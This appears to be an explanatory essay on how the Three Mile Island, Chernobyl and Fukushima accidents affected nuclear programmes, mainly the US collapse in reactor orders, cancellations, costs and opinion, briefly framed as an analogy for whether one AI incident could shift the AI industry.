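# How single reactor accidents changed national nuclear programmes, and whether one AI incident could do the same

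## What happened at the three reactors, and how can one accident affect a whole industry?

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. An explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. People often credit Three Mile Island with ending reactor construction in the United States, Chernobyl with closing Italy's nuclear plants, and Fukushima with closing Germany's. Other countries kept building reactors after the same accidents.

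The history also bears on artificial intelligence, where a failure at one company could change the prospects of the whole industry. People who worry about AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident that does visible but limited harm and so might prompt action against larger risks. The reactor accidents offer some evidence about whether one incident could have that effect.

### How a reactor makes heat

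A nuclear plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has regulated US civilian reactors since 1975, described the typical American plant in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About 100 tons of uranium sit in metal rods half an inch thick and twelve feet long, inside a steel vessel full of water. The water carries off the heat and keeps the chain reaction going.

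Operators can stop fission quickly, but the fragments it leaves behind continue to decay radioactively and give off heat. This decay heat soon drops to a few per cent of the reactor's normal output and then declines slowly. If cooling fails, it is enough to boil away the water and melt the fuel, at about 5,000°F (2,800°C). The NRC's team regarded such a core melt as the only way a reactor could release large amounts of radioactivity. American plants therefore have several backup cooling systems and a nearly airtight containment building around the reactor.

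### The three accidents

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m., and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the control-room light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Fearing that the system was too full, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, and the core overheated. The plant's barriers held almost all the radioactive iodine that left the fuel, but between 13 and 17 curies escaped, along with 2.4 million to 13 million curies of noble gases, which do not build up in the body. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the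 Three Mile Island Accident* gives the average dose to the 2 million people nearby as about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Nobody died of radiation, and official studies found no detectable effect on physical health.

The Chernobyl accident began during an engineering test at low power. Operators had switched off safety systems, and the reactor, which had design flaws, surged out of control. Steam explosions destroyed it, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days. In *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimated the release at about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137. The iodine release was roughly three million times that at Three Mile Island. Two workers died in the immediate aftermath, and radiation sickness killed 28 more. Contaminated milk caused a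 substantial share of more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who were children or adolescents at the time, and 15 of the 6,000 had died by 2005. Estimates of the eventual toll are much higher. *UN report* (2006), a notice in an environmental journal, gives a figure of up to 4,000 deaths from the Chernobyl Forum (2005), which brought together UN bodies and the three worst-affected countries. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, breaks this down into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer, and 3,940 projected cancer deaths among some 586,000 recovery workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. The figure leaves out most of the 5 million people in the wider contaminated zone. UNSCEAR declined to project any total because that would have meant extrapolating from high doses to doses near natural background, which it judged unacceptably uncertain.

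At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami flooded its emergency generators. The reactors had shut down, but without cooling, decay heat melted the fuel in units 1, 2 and 3. *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires de Tchernobyl* (2021), from France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, compares UNSCEAR's figures for the two largest accidents. Fukushima released about 120 petabecquerels of iodine-131, some 7 per cent of the Chernobyl amount, and about 10 of caesium-137, some 12 per cent. UNSCEAR's earlier ranges, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, were 100 to 500 petabecquerels for iodine and 6 to 20 for caesium. UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, told the UN Information Service (2021) that the committee knew of no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and that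 it thought any future cancers were unlikely to be discernible. These findings do not cover the people, many of them old or ill, who died from the strain of the evacuation.

### Five channels from one plant to the rest

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that American promoters of nuclear power had realised by the 1950s that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. An accident can affect other plants through a higher estimate of risk, new rules, higher financing and liability costs, public opinion, and party politics.

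A failure in one reactor is evidence about others, especially those of nearly the same design. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also made the one at Three Mile Island. The operators also interfered wrongly with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and no serious harm followed, but a company engineer warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its cover of water. The Kemeny Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other utilities what operators should do. Chernobyl was much weaker evidence about Western plants because its reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that no Western utility ran.

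After an accident at one plant, regulators can impose new rules on all of them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required stronger equipment, better instruments, new training for operators and regular emergency drills, and it stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Such rules can make reactors both safer and more expensive. The added cost is worst for a half-built plant, whose owner may have to tear out finished work while paying interest on the money borrowed to build it. A regulator's rules apply only in its own country, though, so they cannot by themselves explain how an accident in one country affects another.

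Lenders also have reasons to react to an accident. Nuclear plants need far more capital than plants that burn coal or oil, and they earn nothing until they run. Three Mile Island showed that an owner could lose a new reactor in a morning. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, with roughly two-thirds of that going to replacement electricity, but the damaged reactor never ran again. Liability to the public is an older worry. In 1957, while preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, Congress asked for an estimate of the worst case. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the result as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Where the law makes reactor owners share such costs, as it does in the United States, other owners may have to pay for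 one company's accident.

Public opinion spreads between countries more easily than rules or debts do. Its starting point also differs between countries and over time. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) cites a 1956 American poll in which 69 per cent had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community and 20 per cent expressed concern. By the 1970s the country was in a bitter dispute over nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a fictional Californian reactor, opened in more than 600 cinemas twelve days before the accident in Pennsylvania, so many Americans had a story of a core melt fresh in their minds when the news came.

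Public opposition closes reactors only if a government, a parliament or voters in a referendum decide to close them, and politicians have to see some advantage in it. An accident just before an election can make nuclear power a central campaign issue. It can strengthen a party that already opposed reactors, or give a governing party a chance to drop a policy that was losing it votes. The same shift in opinion may therefore end a nuclear programme in one country and have no effect in another, depending on the coalition in office and the date of the next vote.

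The channels also affect one another. Frightened voters press regulators for stricter rules, stricter rules lengthen construction, and delay raises the interest bill, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome any one channel caused. The channels also differ in how much they depend on the facts. A sound estimate of risk should change only as far as the accident is evidence about other plants, while opinion, finance and politics can change because of what people believe the accident means.

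### Signal value

Three Mile Island was a minor accident by the standards of conventional risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it does. To explain the reaction that followed, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that an accident's effect on society depends heavily on its signal value, meaning how much people infer from it about the chance and scale of future accidents, apart from the harm it did itself. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people think they understand trains and see the crash as one more instance of a familiar danger. But a small accident in a technology that people dread and understand poorly can have enormous consequences, because they see it as a sign of something worse to come.

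Three Mile Island was Slovic's leading example. Nobody died, and he expected few if any later cancers. Yet he held that no other accident in American history had been so costly to society, with effects including stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and a turn to more expensive energy. The Kemeny Commission found that the main health effect near the plant was mental stress.

The commissioners gave the public some grounds for alarm. They traced the accident to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. They blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, and in a passage that Physics Today quoted they called such an accident "eventually inevitable". Suppliers and the NRC served other plants as well, so their weaknesses were weaknesses of the whole industry. Some of the costs Slovic lists may have had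 other causes, since utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979.

### How far one core melt should raise the estimate

We can roughly calculate how much one accident should change an estimate of risk. The Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had produced no melts to count, so his team traced thousands of possible sequences of failure and added up the probabilities of those that ended in melted fuel.

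By March 1979 American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, according to the Kemeny Commission. If the study's rate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^400 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent. With 500 reactor-years it would have been about 2.5 per cent. Events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, so the accident did not refute the study. But if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years would have been 33 per cent. A melt was far more likely in a world of riskier reactors, and anyone who saw one had reason to think that such a world was more probable than before.

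The size of the increase depends on how firmly the observer trusted the original figure. One simple way to express that trust is as an imaginary operating record. Suppose an engineer is as sure of 1 in 20,000 as if she had watched reactors for 20,000 reactor-years and seen one melt. Adding the real record of one melt in 400 reactor-years gives two melts in 20,400, so her estimate roughly doubles. In general, if her trust is equivalent to having seen *a* melts in *b* reactor-years, her new estimate is (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 400), which is the result of using a gamma prior on a Poisson rate.

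| Trust in the figure of 1 in 20,000, as an imaginary record | Estimate after one melt in 400 reactor-years | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: 10 melts in 200,000 reactor-years | 1 in 18,200 | 1.1 times |
| Moderate: 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,200 | 2 times |
| Weak: 0.1 of a melt in 2,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,200 | 9 times |

All three observers start from the same number and see the same accident. Someone who gave the study no weight would use only the record, which is 1 in 400.

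Specialists disagreed about how much to trust the study. Rasmussen's team thought that their accident probabilities might be about five times too high or too low. The Lewis Committee, a panel that reviewed the study, thought these error bounds were "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's code name, reports that analysts at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, replied that the bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by so much. An NRC history partly supports the critics, stating that the method gave realistic odds only when there was enough data and engineers were imaginative enough to think of the important sequences of failure. If they missed a sequence, the total probability would be too low, and nobody could tell from the total that a sequence was missing.

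The Kemeny Commission went further, concluding that on the study's own figures such an accident "should have been expected" within 400 reactor-years. That seems inconsistent with a chance of 2 per cent. The commissioners were most likely referring to the small coolant leak that began the damage, which Rasmussen's team had rated as much more probable than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. If so, the leak was unsurprising, but the core melt was still unexpected.

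The accident also provided reassuring evidence about what happens after a core melts. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, pointed out in his *Supplemental View* that earlier government studies had suggested far more radioactivity would escape from the fuel. A careful observer could therefore raise the estimated frequency of core melts and lower the harm expected from each one. Rasmussen's team had predicted that the typical core melt would kill fewer than one person and do less than $1 million of damage to property. They had left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacement power, which made up nearly all the losses at Three Mile Island, so the accident was worse news for owners and lenders than for neighbours.

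### The counterfactual test

Even where there is a plausible channel for an accident to affect a national programme, the accident may have changed nothing. Reactor programmes were under strain from costs, falling demand or political opposition at various times and places, and some would have shrunk without an accident. An accident's effect on a programme is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the accident.

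If a utility cancelled a reactor in 1980 but would have done so anyway for lack of money, Three Mile Island did not cause the cancellation, even if the company mentioned the accident when announcing it. Historians have to infer what would have happened without the accident. They can look at the trend beforehand, at similar countries or plants that fared differently over the same years, and at what the decision-makers wrote at the time. Each kind of evidence can mislead, because trends can change for other reasons, no two countries are alike, and politicians who want to close a reactor have an incentive to cite a disaster. If a government would have shut the same reactors ten years later without any accident, the programme lost only ten years of electricity because of the accident.

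## Did Three Mile Island stop reactor construction in the United States?

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, so most of the collapse in orders came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Construction continued long after the accident. The country had 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of the electricity supply rose from 11 to 19 per cent over those years. But utilities abandoned dozens of reactors after the accident, and they did not complete one ordered after it until 2023. The accident may have had different effects on new orders, on plants already under construction and on later attempts to resume ordering.

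### The record by year

A utility ordered a reactor from a manufacturer, obtained a construction permit, built the plant and then needed a full-power licence to run it. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the number of reactors at each stage. It counts 42 orders for 1973, one more than most other sources.

| Year | Orders | Construction permits | Cancellations | Full-power licences |
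|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–71 | 138 | 84 | 0 | 28 |
| 1972 | 38 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| Total | 259 | 177 | 124 | 132 |

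Utilities placed 108 orders from 1972 to 1974, more than 40 per cent of all the orders in the table, and only 13 in the next four years. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, concludes that the events of 1974 ended the American building programme, five years before Three Mile Island. Davis quotes the last annual industry survey by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. According to the survey, utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. The commission blamed an unexpected drop in demand for electricity and the difficulty of raising money during high inflation.

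The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011) make a similar argument from reactor cancellations in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. About 40 per cent of the cancellations came before 1979, a share that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeat in a later version of the argument. That share alone settles little, because about 60 per cent came afterwards. The annual rate is more informative. Utilities cancelled 10 reactors in 1977 and 13 in 1978, an average of 11.5 a year, and they cancelled an average of 12 a year from 1979 to 1982, so the rate barely changed after the accident.

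The later cancellations did more damage, however, because some of the plants were already being built. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. None of those cancelled before 1980 had reached construction. Of the 40 cancelled from 1980 to 1982, 18 were under construction, and the most advanced was 27 per cent complete. This was partly because utilities first dropped the plants that existed only on paper, but it is also what one would expect if the accident had made partly built plants harder to finish.

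### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities order plants to meet the demand they expect in ten years' time. According to Koomey and Hultman, electricity consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3 per cent a year from the late 1970s until the early 1990s. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 raised prices and slowed the economy. A utility with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts would need about 4,800 more after ten years of growth at 7 per cent, but only about 1,700 more at 3 per cent, a difference equal to the output of almost three large reactors.

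Forecasters took years to accept that demand was growing more slowly. Until 1972, regional councils of utilities predicted growth of roughly 7 per cent or more. They then cut their forecasts almost every year, and by the early 1980s they expected between 1.8 and 4.2 per cent. Meanwhile, utilities kept finishing plants planned for faster growth, and the country had far more capacity than it needed. The usual measure of spare capacity is the reserve margin, the capacity above peak demand as a share of peak demand. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent, enough to cover breakdowns. The national margin reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until at least 1984.

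Weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, because it affected every kind of power plant. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled 100 reactors, with a capacity of almost 110,000 megawatts, but only 39 plants that would have burned coal, oil or gas, with a capacity of about 23,000 megawatts. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, adds that the fossil-fuel capacity utilities built in the 1970s and 1980s exceeded the nuclear capacity they cancelled, so they still needed some new plants and chose cheaper ones.

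Reactors were especially exposed to the cost of capital. Privately owned utilities raised 30 per cent of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53 per cent by 1980, while the yearly sum they needed from outside grew from $1.8 billion to $21.9 billion. By then most utility shares were trading below the value of the assets behind them, so each new issue left existing shareholders worse off, and managers had good reason to build less. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. That was too late to explain why reactor orders fell in 1974, but it helps explain why they did not recover.

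The industry caused some of its own troubles. Manufacturers and utilities moved to much larger reactors before they had learned much from running smaller ones, because they expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt. Builders started work on many plants with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete. When engineers finish a design during construction, workers have to redo parts they have already built, and every new safety rule adds more rework.

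Competition from independent power companies explains the lack of reactor orders in the later 1980s and the 1990s better than it explains the original collapse. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 opened electricity generation to these companies. Until then, a utility could charge its customers for most of what it spent on a plant, even when the plant went over budget. Koomey and Hultman quote Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, who thinks the law halted nuclear construction because it made investors bear the risk of overruns and cancellations. But reactor orders had already fallen to two by the year Congress passed the law, and companies other than utilities generated only 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979, compared with almost 400 billion in 1995.

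The utilities' own explanations mostly agree with this account. The Energy Information Administration took the reasons for each of the 100 cancellations from state regulators' decisions or from the companies themselves. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in 52 cases, lack of finance in 44 and changing regulation in 38, often giving more than one reason. They cited the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage more in the later years, but the other reasons were spread fairly evenly over the period, so complaints about regulation did not come mainly after the accident. The agency warned that a cited reason may not be the true one. State regulators generally let utilities recover only prudent costs, which gave companies a motive to blame their losses on the economy or the NRC instead of their own planning.

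The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federally owned utility, had no trouble raising capital. It still cancelled four reactors in 1982 because its demand forecasts had fallen so far that the plants would have stood idle for years.

The Three Mile Island accident did not prevent the United States from building 1,000 nuclear plants. Utilities ordered only 259 reactors in the industry's first half-century, and they had almost stopped ordering by 1978, the year before the accident. The fleet also grew by more than half in the decade after it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, writing in an abstract that the country had been on the path to energy independence, with a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, and that the accident halted the fleet's growth. The benefits of such a programme might well have been large. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 55 billion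 tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million premature deaths.

At most, then, the accident reduced reactor orders from two a year to none. Its effect on orders could have been large only if they were about to recover in the early 1980s, which seems unlikely given so much spare capacity and such high interest rates. Koomey and Hultman concede that nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but they are convinced that the other causes together mattered more to new orders than Three Mile Island did. The evidence strongly supports them for roughly the first five years after the accident.

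### Plants that were half built in 1979

The accident had a clearer effect on plants that were already under construction. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. At the time, a utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, so the pause affected plants on which the owners had already spent most of the money. No reactor received a full-power licence in 1979, and only two did in 1980.

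After the accident, the NRC imposed new requirements for equipment and operators, ordered studies of small leaks and minor faults, and set up an office to collect reports of malfunctions from every plant. Owners of plants still being designed could include the required changes fairly cheaply, unlike those who had to alter finished work. Utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants.

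The rule on evacuation had the greatest political effect. The NRC would no longer license a plant without an approved emergency plan, which needed the help of local police, schools and hospitals. This gave state and county governments a way to block a reactor even though they had no power to forbid it. On Long Island, Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part in planning for the completed Shoreham plant. The NRC eventually gave the reactor a full-power licence in April 1989, but its owner shut it down two months later and never restarted it. It is hard to see how this could have happened without Three Mile Island, where officials had improvised an evacuation during the accident.

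The NRC was more lenient with plants already in operation. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident, reported that three plants had closed for failing to meet new requirements, while 15 others stayed open under an exemption because their owners could not get equipment in time. The director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained that little had changed.

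Construction times were also growing before 1979. Time reported that the average had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve in 1980, and most of that increase must have come before the accident. But there are signs that the accident delayed some plants further. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest builds took about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972. Times rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. The 1973 and 1974 plants would have been well advanced when the new rules arrived, while builders of later plants could change their plans more easily. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

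### What a delay cost

A delay is expensive even if the owner builds nothing extra, because interest accumulates on the money already spent. Suppose that a utility had spent $1 billion on a half-built plant at the start of 1980, and that new rules then held up the work for two years. If the utility adds each year's interest to its debt, the extra cost on the money already spent is

$1 billion × [(1 + *r*)² − 1],

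where *r* is the yearly rate of interest.

| Yearly interest rate | Interest added by a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| 8 per cent | $166 million |
| 12 per cent | $254 million |
| 20 per cent | $440 million |

The 20 per cent rate was the peak for short-term loans. Utilities financed plants largely with long-term bonds, for which about 12 per cent was more realistic in 1980. At that rate, a two-year delay added interest equal to a quarter of what the owner had already spent, excluding any new equipment. The ten-month licensing pause would have added about $100 million to a finished plant that had cost $1 billion.

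Some projects were larger than this. The cover of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, showed a reactor in Washington State that its owner had deferred indefinitely. The reactor was 60 per cent complete and had cost $2.1 billion. Two years' interest on that sum at 12 per cent comes to about $534 million.

These figures overstate the real burden for 1980, since inflation was above 10 per cent and much of the interest only made up for the falling value of the dollar. But the utility still had to raise the cash, and it usually could not charge customers for a plant that was not running. After 1981 inflation fell faster than interest rates, so the real cost of waiting rose.

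The accident was also not the only cause of the delay. Many utilities had so much spare capacity that they didn't need a new plant by the original date, so they slowed the work themselves. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, made this argument in January 1980, less than a year after the accident. Owners who slowed construction to save cash ended up paying more interest, and new rules were more likely to take effect before their plants were finished.

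### What the cost studies show

Studies agree that construction costs began rising well before 1979. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that reactors completed in 1978 cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those completed in 1971. He thought the industry's growth was one cause, because as the number of reactors increased, regulators had to make each one safer to keep the total risk from rising. On this view, the NRC would have tightened its rules in the 1980s even without Three Mile Island, though probably more slowly.

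Events before the accident support him. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. Walker and Wellock write that the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. It drew the NRC's attention to fires and to single faults that could disable several backup systems at once. Cooper counts hundreds of safety regulations written or revised during the 1970s, and notes that by 1978 utilities had cancelled more nuclear capacity than they had completed.

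In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction. They estimated that among American plants begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs rose by about 23 per cent with each later year of construction start. Plants finished after the accident were much more expensive, but their costs rose more slowly, by 5 to 10 per cent a year. Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a published reply that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. This matters for Three Mile Island because delay was one of the main ways the accident could make a half-built plant more expensive.

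*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 was in "soft" costs, such as the supervision of labour, so added equipment was not the main expense. Changes to safety rules can also raise soft costs, because engineers have to redesign the work and supervisors have to oversee people redoing it. The study does not establish how much of the extra labour was due to regulation. Costs also rose in France, West Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

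Cooper tried to separate the causes statistically, using data on 251 reactors that American utilities had built or planned. Stricter safety regulation was associated with a lower chance of completion, longer construction and higher costs, while faster growth in demand was associated with a higher chance of completion. With these factors held constant, reactors were still less likely to be completed after Three Mile Island than before. This is the best statistical evidence that the accident itself mattered. But a comparison of the years before and after 1979 also captures the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time, including the second oil shock and the peak in interest rates, unless the model fully accounts for it.

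Regulation was among the reasons for 38 of the 100 reactor cancellations up to 1982. If the same share holds for the 48 reactors that utilities cancelled from 1979 to 1982, regulation contributed to about 18 of them, which is a rough upper estimate of how many would have survived without the accident. The actual number is probably smaller, because some of the rules were older than the accident and most of these plants had other problems as well. However, the estimate leaves out cases where lenders or state officials turned against a plant because of the accident but gave another reason. The accident also delayed the 51 reactors that utilities finished after 1979 and raised their cost, in some cases probably by hundreds of millions of dollars.

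### Public opinion and *The China Syndrome*

Before the accident most Americans accepted nuclear power, though many did not want it nearby. In 1976 California voters rejected a proposal to limit existing plants and prevent new ones, and by 1980 voters in six other states had also defeated measures against nuclear power. But California's legislature passed a law in 1976 barring new sites until the federal government solved the problem of nuclear waste. The law contributed to the cancellation of four planned reactors before the end of 1979.

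Rosa and Dunlap compiled the national surveys in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). Supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents for most of the 1970s. Support fell sharply after Three Mile Island, and by the early 1980s opponents were in the majority. Gallup found that the share of people who opposed a plant within five miles of them rose from 45 per cent in 1976 to 60 per cent in April 1979. Walker and Wellock mention one survey after the accident in which, for the first time, more people opposed new plants than favoured them. The same polls found that most people did not want to close existing plants.

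A Harris poll a year after the accident found that a majority still favoured nuclear power, but a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community. Such views make it very hard to find new sites but leave existing plants fairly secure. When opponents in Maine forced a referendum on closing the state's only nuclear plant, they lost.

The film *The China Syndrome* may also have affected how people saw the accident. As *Nuclear Reaganomics* (Sarkar, 2022) summarises the plot, a Californian utility keeps an unsafe reactor at full power because a shutdown would cost it millions. An inspector has tampered with the X-ray images that would reveal the fault. A supervisor discovers the fraud but fails to persuade the company to act. He seizes the control room to warn the public, and a police team shoots him. In one scene a physicist says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania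 uninhabitable.

People living near Three Mile Island noticed the resemblance, especially after they learned that warnings at the reactor's manufacturer had gone unheeded. The plant's owner had also claimed at first that no radiation had escaped. Local groups that had opposed the plant before 1979 gained members, and residents founded several new ones. In 1981 the industry paid $20 million to settle claims for economic losses within 25 miles and another $5 million for a fund to study public health.

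The accident followed the film's release so closely that it is impossible to measure how much of the change in opinion was due to the film. The film probably increased the accident's signal value by presenting reactor failure as the product of a dishonest industry, when viewers might otherwise have blamed the accident on a faulty valve. But it cannot have affected the fall in orders between 1974 and 1978. Like the polls, it mainly influenced what utilities were willing to try afterwards.

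### Why ordering did not resume

Sarkar points out that the accident also kept nuclear companies from presenting themselves as the alternative to oil when prices rose steeply during the Iranian revolution of 1979. They had done so after the oil shock of 1973. This time they turned to politics. On the morning of the 1980 presidential election, an executive of Bechtel, the country's leading builder of nuclear plants, circulated a 37-page plan to Ronald Reagan's energy advisers for getting the industry "back on its feet". Reagan won, and three of Bechtel's senior people took high office under him, one as deputy secretary of energy. Yet no utility ordered a reactor during his eight years as president, because government support could not make up for surplus capacity, high costs and nervous investors.

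By 1984 OTA was describing nuclear power as an option that no electric utility would seriously consider, although it added that some plants produced reliable, cheap electricity. In 1989 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), attributed the absence of new orders to higher costs and strong public opposition. The accident had contributed to both, so it probably accounted for more of the lack of orders in the late 1980s, when the surplus of the 1970s no longer fully explained it, than in 1979. By then Chernobyl had also happened, and independent companies were building cheaper plants in less time.

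Three Mile Island had exposed the risk that an owner could finish a reactor and then have to wait for permission to run it. The NRC reduced that risk by developing, from 1989, a combined licence that covers both building and running a plant. Rising gas prices and concern about the climate revived interest in new reactors in the 2000s. *Nuclear Energy*, a federal statistical note, records 18 applications for combined licences by the end of 2011, covering 28 reactors. Utilities have so far completed two of those reactors.

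Those two are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Georgia Power first planned reactors with these names in the early 1970s but cancelled them in 1974, citing falling demand forecasts and a lack of finance. It later ordered two reactors of a new design for the same site. According to Dalton (2025), *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*, unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024. The two units were about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

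This revival failed because construction costs rose and natural gas became cheap, and public fear of another Three Mile Island had little to do with it. By 2012, according to Cooper, utilities' estimates of construction costs had tripled since the revival began, and independent analysts expected even higher costs. The accident may still have contributed indirectly by lengthening the gap in reactor orders, during which experienced engineers retired and suppliers left the business. The builders of Vogtle had to train people for work that hardly anyone in the country had done for decades. The gap had begun before 1979, so it is uncertain how much the accident lengthened it.

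Interest in reactors has grown again as data centres need more electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) announced the third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, this one cooled by gas. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes a federal programme that is lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed plants, including Three Mile Island. All three had shut before their licences ran out, largely because their electricity was too expensive.

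Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at the site, was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident and did not restart until 1985. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* reports that it closed on 20 September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034, and lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for such early retirements. The reactor's owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that it would reopen the unit, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Microsoft agreed to buy the power.

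By late 2026 the project was well advanced. The government had lent Constellation $1 billion. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reported in June that the federal energy regulator had let the company transfer 760 megawatts of grid-connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia. In September the NRC found that the restart would have no significant effect on the environment. Constellation still needed an exemption and three licence changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), but the company said the work was ahead of schedule and expected to supply 835 megawatts in 2027.

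No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The Palisades plant in Michigan is closest, but its owner paused loading fuel in August 2026 after a fuel assembly tilted. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that the public money would be better spent on safety, because plants designed in the 1970s and 1980s now face harsher weather than their designers planned for. Some residents near Three Mile Island remain uneasy. The Express article *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026) covers a public meeting in July on emergency planning and the environment. NRC officials said there that the reactor was on track to produce electricity by mid-2027.

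## How did American utilities come to inspect one another after Three Mile Island?

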